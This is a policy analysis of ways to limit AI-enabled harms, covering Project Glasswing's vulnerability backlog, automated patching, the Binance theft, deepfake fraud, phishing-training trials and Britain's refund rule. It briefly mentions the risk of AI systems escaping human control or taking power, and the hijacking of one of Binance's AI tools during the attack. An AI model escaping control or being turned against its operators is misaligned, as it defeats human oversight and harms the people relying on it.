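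### Permanent harm, and who pays

Remedy can't reverse deaths the way it can return stolen money, so reducing harm from an engineered pandemic depends almost entirely on avoidance and defence, which have to work the first time. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle of adaptation in which society learns from incidents. That is reasonable for scams but unacceptable for a disease that could kill millions.

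Nobody can also get back every copy of a model's weights once a developer has published them, whereas a government that restricts a model can lift the restriction if it later decides that the danger was exaggerated. This is a good reason to delay release when there is serious doubt about a catastrophic capability, even for people who reject permanent controls. It is a weaker reason when several equivalent models are already public, because one more adds little danger.

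Adaptation also changes who bears the cost. Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but this is arguably a drawback for everyone who has to pay instead. The developer gets the revenue or prestige from releasing a model, while hospitals pay for new security, banks for refunds and taxpayers for disease monitoring. Small organisations with little money and no security staff are the most likely to go without protection. A developer that doesn't pay for the harm also has less reason to prevent it.

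This objection is about who should pay, and doesn't settle which measure works best. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally put the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. For some AI harms that is clearly the developer, who can test a model once before release and spare thousands of organisations the cost of taking their own precautions. For others it is a bank or a software company. Where defence by others is cheaper, a government can still make developers contribute through a levy or legal liability, and spend the money on hospitals' defences. It would be difficult to collect from a foreign company that gives its model away. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that governments, philanthropists and private organisations all fund adaptation, but don't settle how to divide the cost.

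Toner also does not extend the argument to the risk that AI systems themselves escape human control or take power. She sees the adaptation buffer as a variation on humanity's usual response to technologies that put dangerous tools into the hands of bad people, with which it has long experience. She is much less confident that adapting over time would work against machines more capable than humans, because humanity has never dealt with them.

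The practical case for controls is also stronger there, because if the most capable systems pose the greatest risk of a takeover, policy can focus on those systems. Training them currently takes very large clusters, some with hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, which only a few organisations can build. Toner notes that chip export controls can limit who builds a cluster of that size, though they can't stop someone from running eight processors in a basement. She also sees promise in security features built into chips, which might help the United States and China verify an agreement on advanced AI.

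## Software flaws: Project Glasswing and the race to patch

A software flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its owner doesn't want, such as expose private files. Large programs contain many flaws, and some go unnoticed for decades. A flaw leads to an attack only if someone finds it, works out a reliable way to exploit it, and reaches a computer that still runs the faulty version. In the causal chain, the use is the attempted break-in, the initial harm is unauthorised access, and the impact is whatever the intruder does next, such as stealing money or shutting down a hospital's records.

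Fixing a flaw is defence, since it makes attempts to exploit the flaw fail. A fix takes several steps, which different people usually carry out. A researcher finds the flaw, checks that it is real and reports it privately to the program's maintainers, who look after its code and are often volunteers. The maintainers write, test and release a correction, called a patch. Everyone who runs the program then has to install the patch. If the program is a component of other products, their makers have to update them first.

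A patch protects a system only once someone installs it, and its release alerts attackers to the flaw. According to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Anthropic's security team reported in 2026 that its model had turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, at about $2,000 each. Defenders are much slower. The rating agency Moody's estimated that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026. To give users time, researchers by convention keep a flaw's details private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears if the patch comes early.

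AI has made finding software flaws much faster. It has done less to speed up the other steps, which depend on people reading reports, making decisions and restarting machines.

### Anthropic's head start for defenders

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to try to get through these steps before attackers have equally capable AI. The company believed that no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model as good at hacking as its new Claude Mythos Preview. It therefore withheld the model from general release and gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, among them Microsoft, Cisco and Cloudflare.

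Project Glasswing uses a diffusion control to give defenders more time, much as Toner recommends. That time was short because open-weight models had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview by the autumn.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Several told Anthropic that they were finding flaws over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, found 2,000 flaws and rated 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one release of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two releases earlier with an older Claude model.

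Firefox is close to the ideal case for this kind of defence. Mozilla pays engineers to work on it, can ship fixes without outside approval, and updates most users' browsers automatically. Other companies also fix their own code quickly. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that finds flaws and proposes corrections, customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic later fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

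Patching is harder when the people who find a flaw don't control the software. One of the flaws Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices. It would have let a criminal run a fake bank website that looked entirely genuine. The maintainers have patched it, but each manufacturer that built wolfSSL into a product still has to pass the patch on, and some devices will probably never receive it.

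Anthropic has since widened access in stages. In August it let business customers scan their code with the successor model, Claude Mythos 5. These customers receive the scan results but cannot use the model directly (The Next Web, *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds*, 2026), so the diffusion control remains in place. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. In October the company merged Glasswing with another access programme into three tiers. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (2026) reports that experts still saw fixing flaws as the bottleneck.

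### The count from May to November

Most of the partners' work isn't public. But Anthropic also does its own scans of open-source software (programs whose code anyone can read and use) and publishes a running count of the results. By late May it had scanned more than 1,000 projects that much of the internet depends on.

Each finding starts as a candidate, a possible flaw that the model has flagged but no one has confirmed. Anthropic passes some candidates to six outside security firms, which try to reproduce the problem and write a report if it is real. It sends others to maintainers without that check, sometimes because the maintainers have asked for every candidate. The May figures below are quoted from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) and Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). The November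 figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

| Step | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Average increase per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 27 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 | 26 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 | 13 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 3 |

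Over these 164 days, maintainers received 3,491 more reports and released 532 more patches. The number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458, about 18 a day. At this rate of about three patches a day, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years even if Anthropic never sent another report. To stop it growing, maintainers would have to release patches six to seven times as fast.

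The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but over the same period the share of reports that maintainers had acknowledged fell from 91% to 71%. Some maintainers may have stopped answering.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Many reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers fixed flaws without announcing it, and the people who fix open-source software were already overloaded. Several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. By November, the first reason no longer explained much. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of the flaws reported by then would still have had no known patch more than five months later.

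However, the backlog of 4,458 includes unchecked reports that may be wrong, flaws that maintainers have decided not to fix, and unannounced repairs that Anthropic has missed, so it is larger than the number of flaws awaiting a patch. Maintainers also seem to deal with the worst problems first. In May they had patched 75 of the 530 reported flaws rated high or critical (14%), but only about 2% of the rest. Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can only include flaws already patched, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

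However, maintainers received more than 21 reports a day, because that figure excludes duplicates that still had to be read. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the November total was lower than October's because the company had found many duplicates among its own reports and stopped counting them.

Flaws also queue up before they reach maintainers. Nearly 32,000 candidates had not received outside review by November, up from about 21,000 in May. Anthropic also had a backlog of confirmed flaws that it lacked the capacity to report. Finding more flaws would not help users at this point, because every later step is already behind.

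### VulnCheck's criticism

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from the security company VulnCheck, gives a much bleaker figure of 217 fixes for 37,966 findings, or about 0.6%. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity, who has tracked the project since April, calls this a "staggering failure".

Both numbers are genuine, but they are a poor comparison. The 37,966 findings include every candidate flaw, most of which nobody has checked or sent to a maintainer. Maintainers can only fix flaws they know about, so the 5,087 reported flaws are a fairer base for measuring how many have been fixed.

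The 217 is the number of findings marked "fixed" on 2 November in a ledger that Anthropic publishes alongside its dashboard. The ledger has one line for each finding Anthropic has reported or plans to report. The dashboard total of 629 covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compares the two records and treats the 217 as part of the 629, which leaves 412 patched flaws with some other status in the ledger. The ledger may simply be out of date, because Anthropic updates it in occasional batches and holds back details until the waiting period ends.

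The two records have not matched from the start. In June, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) found only 27 flaws marked as fixed, although the dashboard showed 88 published advisories. Anthropic could have avoided much of this argument by reconciling the two records.

VulnCheck's interpretation of the duplicates is weaker. Duplicates rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November, and Garrity takes this as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. But Anthropic defines a duplicate as a ledger entry that repeats another of its own findings. If an outsider already knew of the flaw, the entry counts as withdrawn, and there were 419 withdrawals for all reasons. The duplicates do show that Anthropic was slow to sort its findings.

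Garrity also counts 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the public catalogue of known flaws, about 0.5% of the year's total. Attackers are known to have exploited only two of them. He takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. He may be right, but exploitation would also be rare if defenders had patched the flaws before attackers could use them. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing which flaws attackers would have found on their own.

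VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, and Cornelißen notes that its article ends with an advertisement for its products. The count also leaves out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own code, which could be the larger part of the project's benefit. But Anthropic has a commercial interest too, and outsiders can't verify the partners' totals. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, June 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the company's refusal to release details "a big problem" and rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do.

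Some evidence comes from outside the two companies. Epoch AI examined flaws published by 21 well-known organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Mozilla, and found that the number of severe ones jumped in 2026. It attributes part of the jump to flaws becoming easier to find, but it can't tell how much any one model contributed.

Anthropic's accuracy figure also has limits. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only about a sixth of all candidates, and their total includes duplicates and real flaws that maintainers will not fix. Claude's severity ratings are more doubtful. The firms gave the same rating as Claude in 88% of cases, but Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical and maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Maintainers know how people use their software, so they can often see that a flaw is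 unlikely to matter in practice.

Garrity's main point survives all of this. On Anthropic's own figures, seven out of eight reported flaws in open-source software had no known patch.

### Maintainers and the opt-in scanner

The fullest account from a project that receives reports of software flaws comes from curl, a free program that many phones, cars and servers use to transfer data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, who has led curl for almost thirty years, writes about its security work on his blog.

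According to Cornelißen, Mythos produced five "confirmed" findings in curl in May. After hours of checking, Stenberg's team was left with one low-severity flaw. Many other people with AI tools were also sending in reports. In the summer, the team stopped accepting vulnerability reports until 3 August to give maintainers a holiday (Stenberg, daniel.haxx.se, 2026). It also postponed the next release by two weeks.

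On 15 September, an Anthropic researcher reported one of the worst flaws in curl for a long time, found with a new scanning service. The curl team confirmed it within hours and cut two weeks from its release schedule to get the fix out. Stenberg praised the report highly on daniel.haxx.se, though he judged a successful attack unlikely because so many conditions had to be met. Maintainers can't ignore the flood of reports, because one of them may be serious.

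On 26 October, curl began requiring people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public. Stenberg hopes that outsiders will help assess and fix them. He admits that the change gives attackers slightly more time to exploit minor flaws, and sees no way to avoid this. He describes the maintainers as overloaded and writes, "We aim to not drown." The increase in reports has thus led a well-run project to give up some of its secrecy, a side effect that counts of findings and patches don't include.

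Anthropic opened the new service, OSS Scanner, to other projects on 8 October. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had by then found over 29,000 candidate flaws but manually reviewed only about 6,000. Projects that sign up therefore receive the model's reports without human review. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), the service is meant for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Projects can pause the reports or leave the service, and unreviewed findings carry no 90-day deadline.

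In early tests, security testers examined 97 findings rated high or critical in 48 projects and found only one invalid, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*. Another 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, which makes widely used encryption software, told Pogorelec that AI reports had been "appalling" 18 months earlier, but that Anthropic's were now as good as people's and sometimes better.

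curl signed up at the end of October and received 45 reports on 5 November. Stenberg gives the team's verdicts in daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs with no real security risk.
- 3 were not bugs at all.
- 1 was so wrong that its proposed change would have created the very flaw it warned about.

VulnCheck questioned Anthropic's accuracy using an earlier, partial tally, in which the team had decided that 19 of 34 reports did not describe vulnerabilities. The final tally is worse, with 40 of 45 rejected. But the scanner had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity, so the result doesn't contradict the test of serious findings, and 41 of the reports identified something worth fixing. Stenberg complains that the scanner too readily labels bugs as vulnerabilities and that its reports are far too long. If the findings remain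 this minor, curl may leave the programme.

The scanner removes a bottleneck at Anthropic by moving the checking to maintainers. This works well for projects with spare time but badly for those that already have a backlog. Requiring projects to opt in helps, because each can judge its own capacity, but the projects with the fewest people will get the least protection.

Better preparation can reduce the burden on both scanners and maintainers. Before scanning its projects, the Apache Software Foundation, which supports hundreds of open-source programs, reviewed a description of the threats each one is supposed to withstand. Its *Security scanning at Foundation scale* reports that this cut the cost of scanning by about a fifth and spared maintainers from findings that didn't matter. Cornelißen's own small service checks each finding before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120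 reports to 15 projects. The service kept to a volume it could check by hand, so this fix rate is weak evidence of what would happen with thousands of reports.

Anthropic plans to shorten its disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days in January 2027, according to EconoTimes. A shorter period could warn users sooner about flaws that attackers may find anyway if capable models are widely available. But if maintainers miss the deadline, publication could reveal unpatched flaws to attackers.

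### AI systems that write the patches

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had already run a competition to automate more of the work. In the AI Cyber Challenge, teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws in real open-source programs without human help. The organisers planted flaws in the code so that they could score the results.

Seven systems competed in the final, and DARPA announced the results in Las Vegas in August 2025. Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 of them, or 80%. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied 11 patches for real flaws. Each task cost about $152 on average. Team Atlanta, led from the Georgia Institute of Technology, won the first prize of $4 million. Two security firms, Trail of Bits and Theori, came second and third.

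That 80% is not directly comparable with Glasswing's 12%, because a patch in the competition only had to pass the organisers' tests. In real software, automatic patching shortens maintainers' work, but they must still decide whether a patch breaks anything for existing users, whether it fixes the cause or only the symptom, and whether others can maintain it. Anthropic's scanner often proposes patches too. Stenberg found some of them almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through the report and write the fix.

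After the competition, the teams published their systems for anyone to use, and DARPA and its partner agency ARPA-H offered a further $1.4 million to help bring them into critical software. But *OSS-CRS* (2026), a paper on making the systems usable elsewhere, reports that all seven were largely unusable outside their original teams because they depended on cloud infrastructure set up for the competition. After the paper's researchers adapted the winning system to run on ordinary machines, the system found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects.

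Trail of Bits has since put its own people to work on fixes. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how the firm's engineers helped tighten checks on new releases and repair individual flaws for the Python programming language's website. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, fixed the problems the firm reported almost immediately. This approach is slower than sending out thousands of reports, but it adds skilled labour to patching, where labour is short. Anthropic's fund would do the most good by paying for the same kind of work, since more scanning would mainly lengthen the queue of flaws waiting to be fixed.

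### Remedy after the Binance theft

Better patching won't stop every break-in, and some attacks depend more on deceiving people than on faulty code. On 29 October 2026 hackers broke into Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea. The company put the total impact at about $6.3 billion, making it one of the largest thefts ever.

Publicly available information suggests AI played a limited part in the theft. Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigation had found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's own AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the hijacking was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. The theft is therefore weak evidence about what criminals can do with powerful models. It is better evidence of the risk of giving AI tools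 access to valuable systems. It is also a good test of remedy, which works the same way however the thieves got in.

The $6.3 billion was not the final loss, because it included roughly $3 billion that Binance described as frozen on the networks that record cryptocurrency transactions, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Puts Breach Impact at $6.3 Billion, Including Frozen Assets* (2026). Thieves can't move frozen money, but its owner hasn't necessarily recovered it. By 22 November, Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) put the frozen amount at $2.85 billion, with another $2.35 billion still in wallets linked to the attack. The thieves had sent about $149 million in bitcoin through services that mix many people's coins to make them hard to trace. That leaves about $950 million of the $6.3 billion unaccounted for, although changes in cryptocurrency prices could explain some of the gap. Binance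 had not confirmed how much it had recovered.

Binance lifted its freeze on withdrawals on 27 November and said users' assets were fully backed, according to Cabral (2026), in *Binance lifts crypto withdrawal freeze as '$6.3bn theft recovery complete'*. By early December it had reimbursed affected users from its emergency fund and its own resources. Brooks (2026), in *Binance Repays Users After $6.3B Hack, but SAFU Is Half Full*, reports that the fund then held about $500 million, half its target, and that Binance had given no date for refilling it.

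Repayment and freezing reduce different parts of the damage. Repayment moved the loss from customers to Binance but took nothing from the thieves. United Nations experts have reported for years that North Korea uses stolen cryptocurrency to pay for its weapons programmes. Refunding customers does not reduce that harm, but freezing the stolen money does, because it keeps the money from being spent. Freezing may also work as avoidance if thieves come to expect to lose half of what they steal, although a government that can still reach billions of dollars has plenty of reason to try again.

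This remedy also depended on the victim being rich. Even at its full target of $1 billion, Binance's emergency fund would have covered less than a sixth of the reported impact, so most of the protection came from the company's other resources and from the freeze. Mt. Gox, once the largest bitcoin exchange, went bankrupt in 2014 after hackers emptied it, and its customers waited about ten years for repayments to begin.

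## Impersonation scams: staff training, bank checks and refunds

In an impersonation scam, a criminal pretends to be someone the victim trusts, such as a relative, a manager or a bank, and asks for money or a password. This doesn't require a software flaw, so software patches don't prevent it. In the causal chain, the use is the fake call or message, the initial harm is the victim sending the money or giving away the password, and the impact is the resulting loss. Checks that stop a payment are therefore defence, and refunds are a remedy.

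AI makes several parts of the deception easier. A language model can write fluent messages in any major language and adapt each one to its recipient. Voice-cloning software can imitate a person from a short recording, so a parent may hear what sounds like their daughter asking for money after an accident. Criminals can also prepare a fake video in advance or use software that replaces one face with another during a live call.

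Face-swapping can fool companies as well as individuals. In August 2023, Hong Kong police arrested nine people suspected of using stolen identities and a face-swapping program to borrow HK$200,000 from online lenders, according to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a June 2024 written answer to a legislator.

### The Arup video call

In January 2024, criminals used a fake video call to steal HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) from Arup, a British engineering firm. An employee in the finance department of its Hong Kong office received a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, asking for help with a secret transaction. The employee joined a video call with what looked like the finance chief and other colleagues. Fortune (2024) reported that the employee had some initial suspicions but did as the callers asked. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank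 accounts over a week, according to the South China Morning Post, and discovered the fraud only after raising the matter with headquarters, according to Dezeen.

Hong Kong police believe that the criminals made the video beforehand from public recordings of the finance chief, so the people on screen could not have answered questions. After giving instructions, the criminals made an excuse to end the meeting and continued by instant message.

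Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, called the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025). Nobody had broken into the company's systems. Greig later spent about 45 minutes faking a live video of himself with open-source software, and the result wasn't very convincing.

A crude fake was enough because it only had to overcome one employee's doubts about a message. The theft then depended on an older weakness, because money kept leaving the company for days before the employee checked with headquarters. In May 2024, criminals used a similar method on a trading company in Hong Kong. They contacted an employee on WhatsApp, held a video meeting of nearly 30 minutes and obtained almost HK$4 million.

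Avoidance would have been difficult in both cases because the criminals used public videos, and a large company can hardly keep videos of its senior managers off the internet.

### How much fraud involves AI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts losses reported to its Internet Crime Complaint Center at more than $20 billion. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, this was the first edition to give separate figures for complaints that mention AI.

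| Complaints to the FBI in 2025 | Number | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,008,597 | $20.877 billion | $20,700 |
| Those that mention AI | 22,364 | $893 million | $39,900 |

Complaints that mention AI made up about 2% of the total and 4% of the losses. The true share is probably larger, because victims often can't tell whether a criminal used AI. For example, the FBI recorded losses of $3 billion from business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier to redirect a payment. Victims mentioned AI in cases worth only $30.3 million (1%), which is little more than Arup alone lost in a week. More of these criminals probably used AI, since a free tool can write better emails than most people do.

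Errors are possible in the other direction too. For example, a victim may mention AI because the criminal was selling shares in a fake AI company.

Figures from elsewhere are no clearer. Hong Kong police recorded only three deepfake fraud cases between January and November 2024, according to the Hong Kong Government. The government's *LCQ11* explained in July 2026 that police do not count blackmail cases involving AI separately because they regard AI as a tool rather than a category of crime.

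Criminals in Britain stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud of all kinds in 2025, 4% more than the year before. The figure is from Payment Expert's *UK Finance* (2026), an article on the annual report of the banks' trade association. About £703 million of this was in unauthorised payments, where criminals used a victim's card or account without permission. Victims made the other £577 million in payments themselves.

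It is hard to say how fast the threat is growing without good figures on the use of AI in these scams. This gap matters less for choosing a response, because a bank can hold a suspicious payment without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote the email behind it.

### A trial of phishing training

Many organisations teach staff to recognise fakes. A common method is to send simulated phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks the link. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this method with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation.

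The trial ran in eight monthly rounds between January and October 2023 and used ten different emails. The organisation assigned each employee at random to one of five groups. Employees in four of the groups saw a training page if they clicked on a link. Depending on the group, the page gave general advice or discussed the email they had just received, and it was either plain text or an interactive exercise. Employees in the fifth group, the control group, saw only an error message.

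On average, the share of employees who clicked was 1.7 percentage points lower in the trained groups than in the control group. The choice of email made a much bigger difference, as fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. By the end of the study, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

These differences make a control group necessary. If a company sends the vacation email in January and the password email in June, its failure rate will fall sharply even if nobody has learned anything.

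The result was weak partly because employees saw the training only if they clicked, so in any month most of them received none. Those who saw it paid little attention. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. People who had finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fail later than people who had started one without finishing, but this may be because more careful people are more likely to finish. The compulsory annual security course didn't seem to help either, since employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months before.

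Other large studies also found that training helped little or not at all. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain et al., 2021) followed 14,000 employees of another organisation for 15 months and found signs that training did harm. Among the half who received training, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the other half. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) found that training brought a small improvement, but Ho and colleagues note that emails threatening consequences for the next failure worked just as well. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) found the training it studied ineffective.

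A small improvement helps even less when criminals can target many people. Suppose 20 employees receive the same email and each independently has a 10% chance of clicking. The chance that at least one clicks is 88%. If training lowers each person's chance to 8.3%, the overall chance falls only to 82%.

The San Diego trial measured clicks on links, not payments or reactions to a cloned voice, and a click doesn't always lead to a theft. A finance team that rehearses one procedure may well learn more than a nurse who closes a web page after seven seconds. But if AI helps criminals write more messages as tempting as the vacation email, the extra clicks could easily outweigh the benefit of training.

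### Checks that don't depend on spotting a fake

Hong Kong police advise people to ask a suspicious caller to turn their head, and to watch for anything odd in the picture. This test would have exposed a recording like the one Arup's employee saw, but it will become less reliable as live fakes improve. The police also advise people to confirm by phone any request for money that arrives by video or audio, which works however good the fake is.

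Companies can turn that advice into a call-back rule. Before paying on the strength of a message or an incoming call, staff must ring the supposed sender on a number the company already has, not one given in the message. Which?, a British consumer organisation, similarly advises the public to break off contact and then call the number on their bank card, or 159 to reach their bank. The rule has to cover requests from senior managers too, because criminals often pose as a boss who demands secrecy and can't be disturbed.

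A second-approval rule requires two people to agree to a large payment. If a fake would deceive each of them one time in ten, and they judge it independently, it will deceive both one time in a hundred. Most of this benefit disappears if the second person signs whatever the first has signed, or if both watched the same fake call.

Payee-name checks compare the name a customer enters with the name on the receiving account. Britain's largest banking groups began using such a check, Confirmation of Payee, in 2020. It can expose a criminal who claims to be the customer's builder but gives the details of a stranger's account. It doesn't help if the criminal controls an account in a suitable name, or has an excuse ready for the mismatch.

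Payment delays give the victim time to have doubts and the bank time to ask questions. British transfers normally arrive almost at once, and the money can be gone before anyone notices a mistake. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for Britain's payments regulator, reports that some banks now hold payments that look risky while specialist staff talk to the customer to "break the spell". The holds also delay some legitimate payments.

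At Arup, a call to the finance chief's usual number would probably have stopped the theft before the first transfer. A one-day delay alone might have achieved nothing, because the employee kept sending money for a week.

AI can also help with these checks. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had helped staff at a bank in Project Glasswing detect and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. A criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. The case shows why a bank shouldn't rely on a message from the right address or an incoming call that sounds right. But it is a single success, reported by the company that makes the model. To judge the tool, we would need to know how many frauds it missed and how many genuine payments it flagged.

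The case for call-backs and second approvals rests mainly on reasoning and on incidents like these, so it would be useful to test them as carefully as San Diego tested training. A company with many offices could introduce a call-back rule in a random half of them, then send fake payment requests to every office and compare how often each half pays.

### Britain's refund rule

When a criminal tricks someone into making a bank transfer, British banks call it authorised push payment (APP) fraud. Banks already had to refund many unauthorised payments, but until 2024 refunds for APP fraud depended on a voluntary code. In 2023, firms that had signed the code returned 68% of their customers' losses, while other firms returned 17%, excluding TSB, which had its own refund guarantee.

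The Payment Systems Regulator made refunds compulsory for payments from 7 October 2024. The main terms are:

- Who qualifies: individuals, very small businesses and small charities that send money from one British account to another that they don't control.
- Cap: £85,000 per claim. The customer's bank may also deduct up to £100.
- Deadline: the customer's bank must pay within five business days, with some exceptions. Customers have 13 months to report the fraud.
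- Split: the sending bank and the receiving bank each bear half of the refund.
- Lack of care: a bank can refuse customers who are too careless, for example about its warnings. It can't do this, or deduct the £100, if a customer's vulnerability made it hard for them to protect themselves.
- Exclusions: payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, most transfers between a customer's own accounts, and ordinary disputes about goods or services.

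Arup would not have qualified for a refund even if the fraud had happened in Britain, because the company is too large. Its loss was also more than 200 times the cap.

Suppose a retired teacher gets a call in her grandson's cloned voice and sends £10,000 to an account at another bank. She reports it the next day. Her bank deducts £100 and refunds her £9,900, then collects half of the refund from the receiving bank.

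| | Without a refund | With a refund |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | loses £10,000 | loses £100 |
| Her bank | loses nothing | loses £4,950 |
| Receiving bank | loses nothing | loses £4,950 |
| Criminal | gains £10,000 | gains £10,000 |

The refund spares the teacher a serious loss, but the total loss is still £10,000 and the criminal is no worse off. Only recovering the money would change that. After the rule came into force, sending banks recovered 16% of the value of eligible claims. At that rate, the banks would recover £1,600 and the criminal would keep £8,400.

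The rule can still prevent later thefts, because it gives banks a stronger financial reason to find the "mule" accounts where criminals collect stolen money. These accounts often belong to other people. Before October 2024, the bank that held such an account generally paid nothing towards the victim's refund. Now a theft like the teacher's costs that bank £4,950.

One payment firm told Frontier Economics that this new liability led its chief executive to order a review of its fraud controls. The firm added payment holds, closer monitoring of incoming money and clearer warnings. Its losses were about 50% below forecast, even though it was handling many more payments.

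### Fraud losses under the rule

By the end of March 2026, banks had refunded £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in eligible claims, and had closed 82% of claims within five business days, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). Frontier Economics also included most of the claims that banks judged ineligible, and found that the share of losses refunded rose from 54% before the rule to 65% after it. The 65% figure is the better guide for someone who has just lost money to a scam. The share ranged from 21% to 94% across firms, partly because they record their data differently.

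Fraud itself also fell. Frontier Economics estimates that APP scams over the main payment system cost £73 million less in the rule's first year than in 2023, a drop of 21%. UK Finance reported a rise in APP claims in 2025. The two findings are compatible because UK Finance counts a claim when a bank closes it, while Frontier Economics counts a scam when it happens. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the claims closed in 2025 concerned older scams.

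To compare periods fairly, Frontier Economics counted only scams that victims had reported within six months, so it can't tell whether investment scams have fallen.

It also had no control group, since the rule applied to every firm at once, so it compared firms with each other as indirect evidence. The five that had received the most stolen money relative to their total payments cut that rate by between 52% and 94%. The five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most, and some didn't cut it at all. This fits the theory that firms with more to lose would try harder. But it could also be because extreme figures tend to move back towards the average, and because firms with weak controls had more easy improvements to make. Interviews with firms make it more likely that the rule caused a good part of the fall, but nobody can say how much.

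According to the evaluation's figures, higher refund rates gave victims an extra £39 million a year, which is a transfer from the banks. The £73 million fall in fraud is a real saving, because that money no longer goes to criminals. Banks spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, which leaves a net gain of £17 million to £29 million.

That gain could disappear if the rule pushed scammers towards payments it doesn't cover. Losses from APP scams that send money abroad, which fall outside the rule, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier Economics estimated the rule's net effect by assuming that it caused this entire £39 million increase and that slowly reported scams fell as much as others, saving £18 million. The result ranges from a net loss of £4 million to a net gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics believes the true figure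 is positive because fraud would probably have grown without the rule, partly because of AI. This is plausible but can't be measured.

It is too early to conclude that losses are still falling. Refunds reached £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the highest quarterly total since the rule began. Some increase was to be expected, because the rule covers only payments made since October 2024 and many victims claim late.

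### Do refunds make people careless?

Refunds may create moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the cost. Customers who expect a refund may pay less attention to warnings, and some may claim money for scams that never happened.

There is little sign so far of careless customers or made-up claims. Banks rejected 3% of claims for lack of care in the first 18 months, and 2% in early 2026. In the evaluation, they rejected 0.2% of claims because the customer had made up the fraud.

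These low rates are weaker evidence than they seem. Banks told Frontier Economics that they struggle to apply the standard of care even when they think a customer has been careless, and a few suspect that more claims are false than they can prove. One firm rejected over a quarter of claims for lack of care while others rejected none, which probably reflects differences between the firms more than between their customers.

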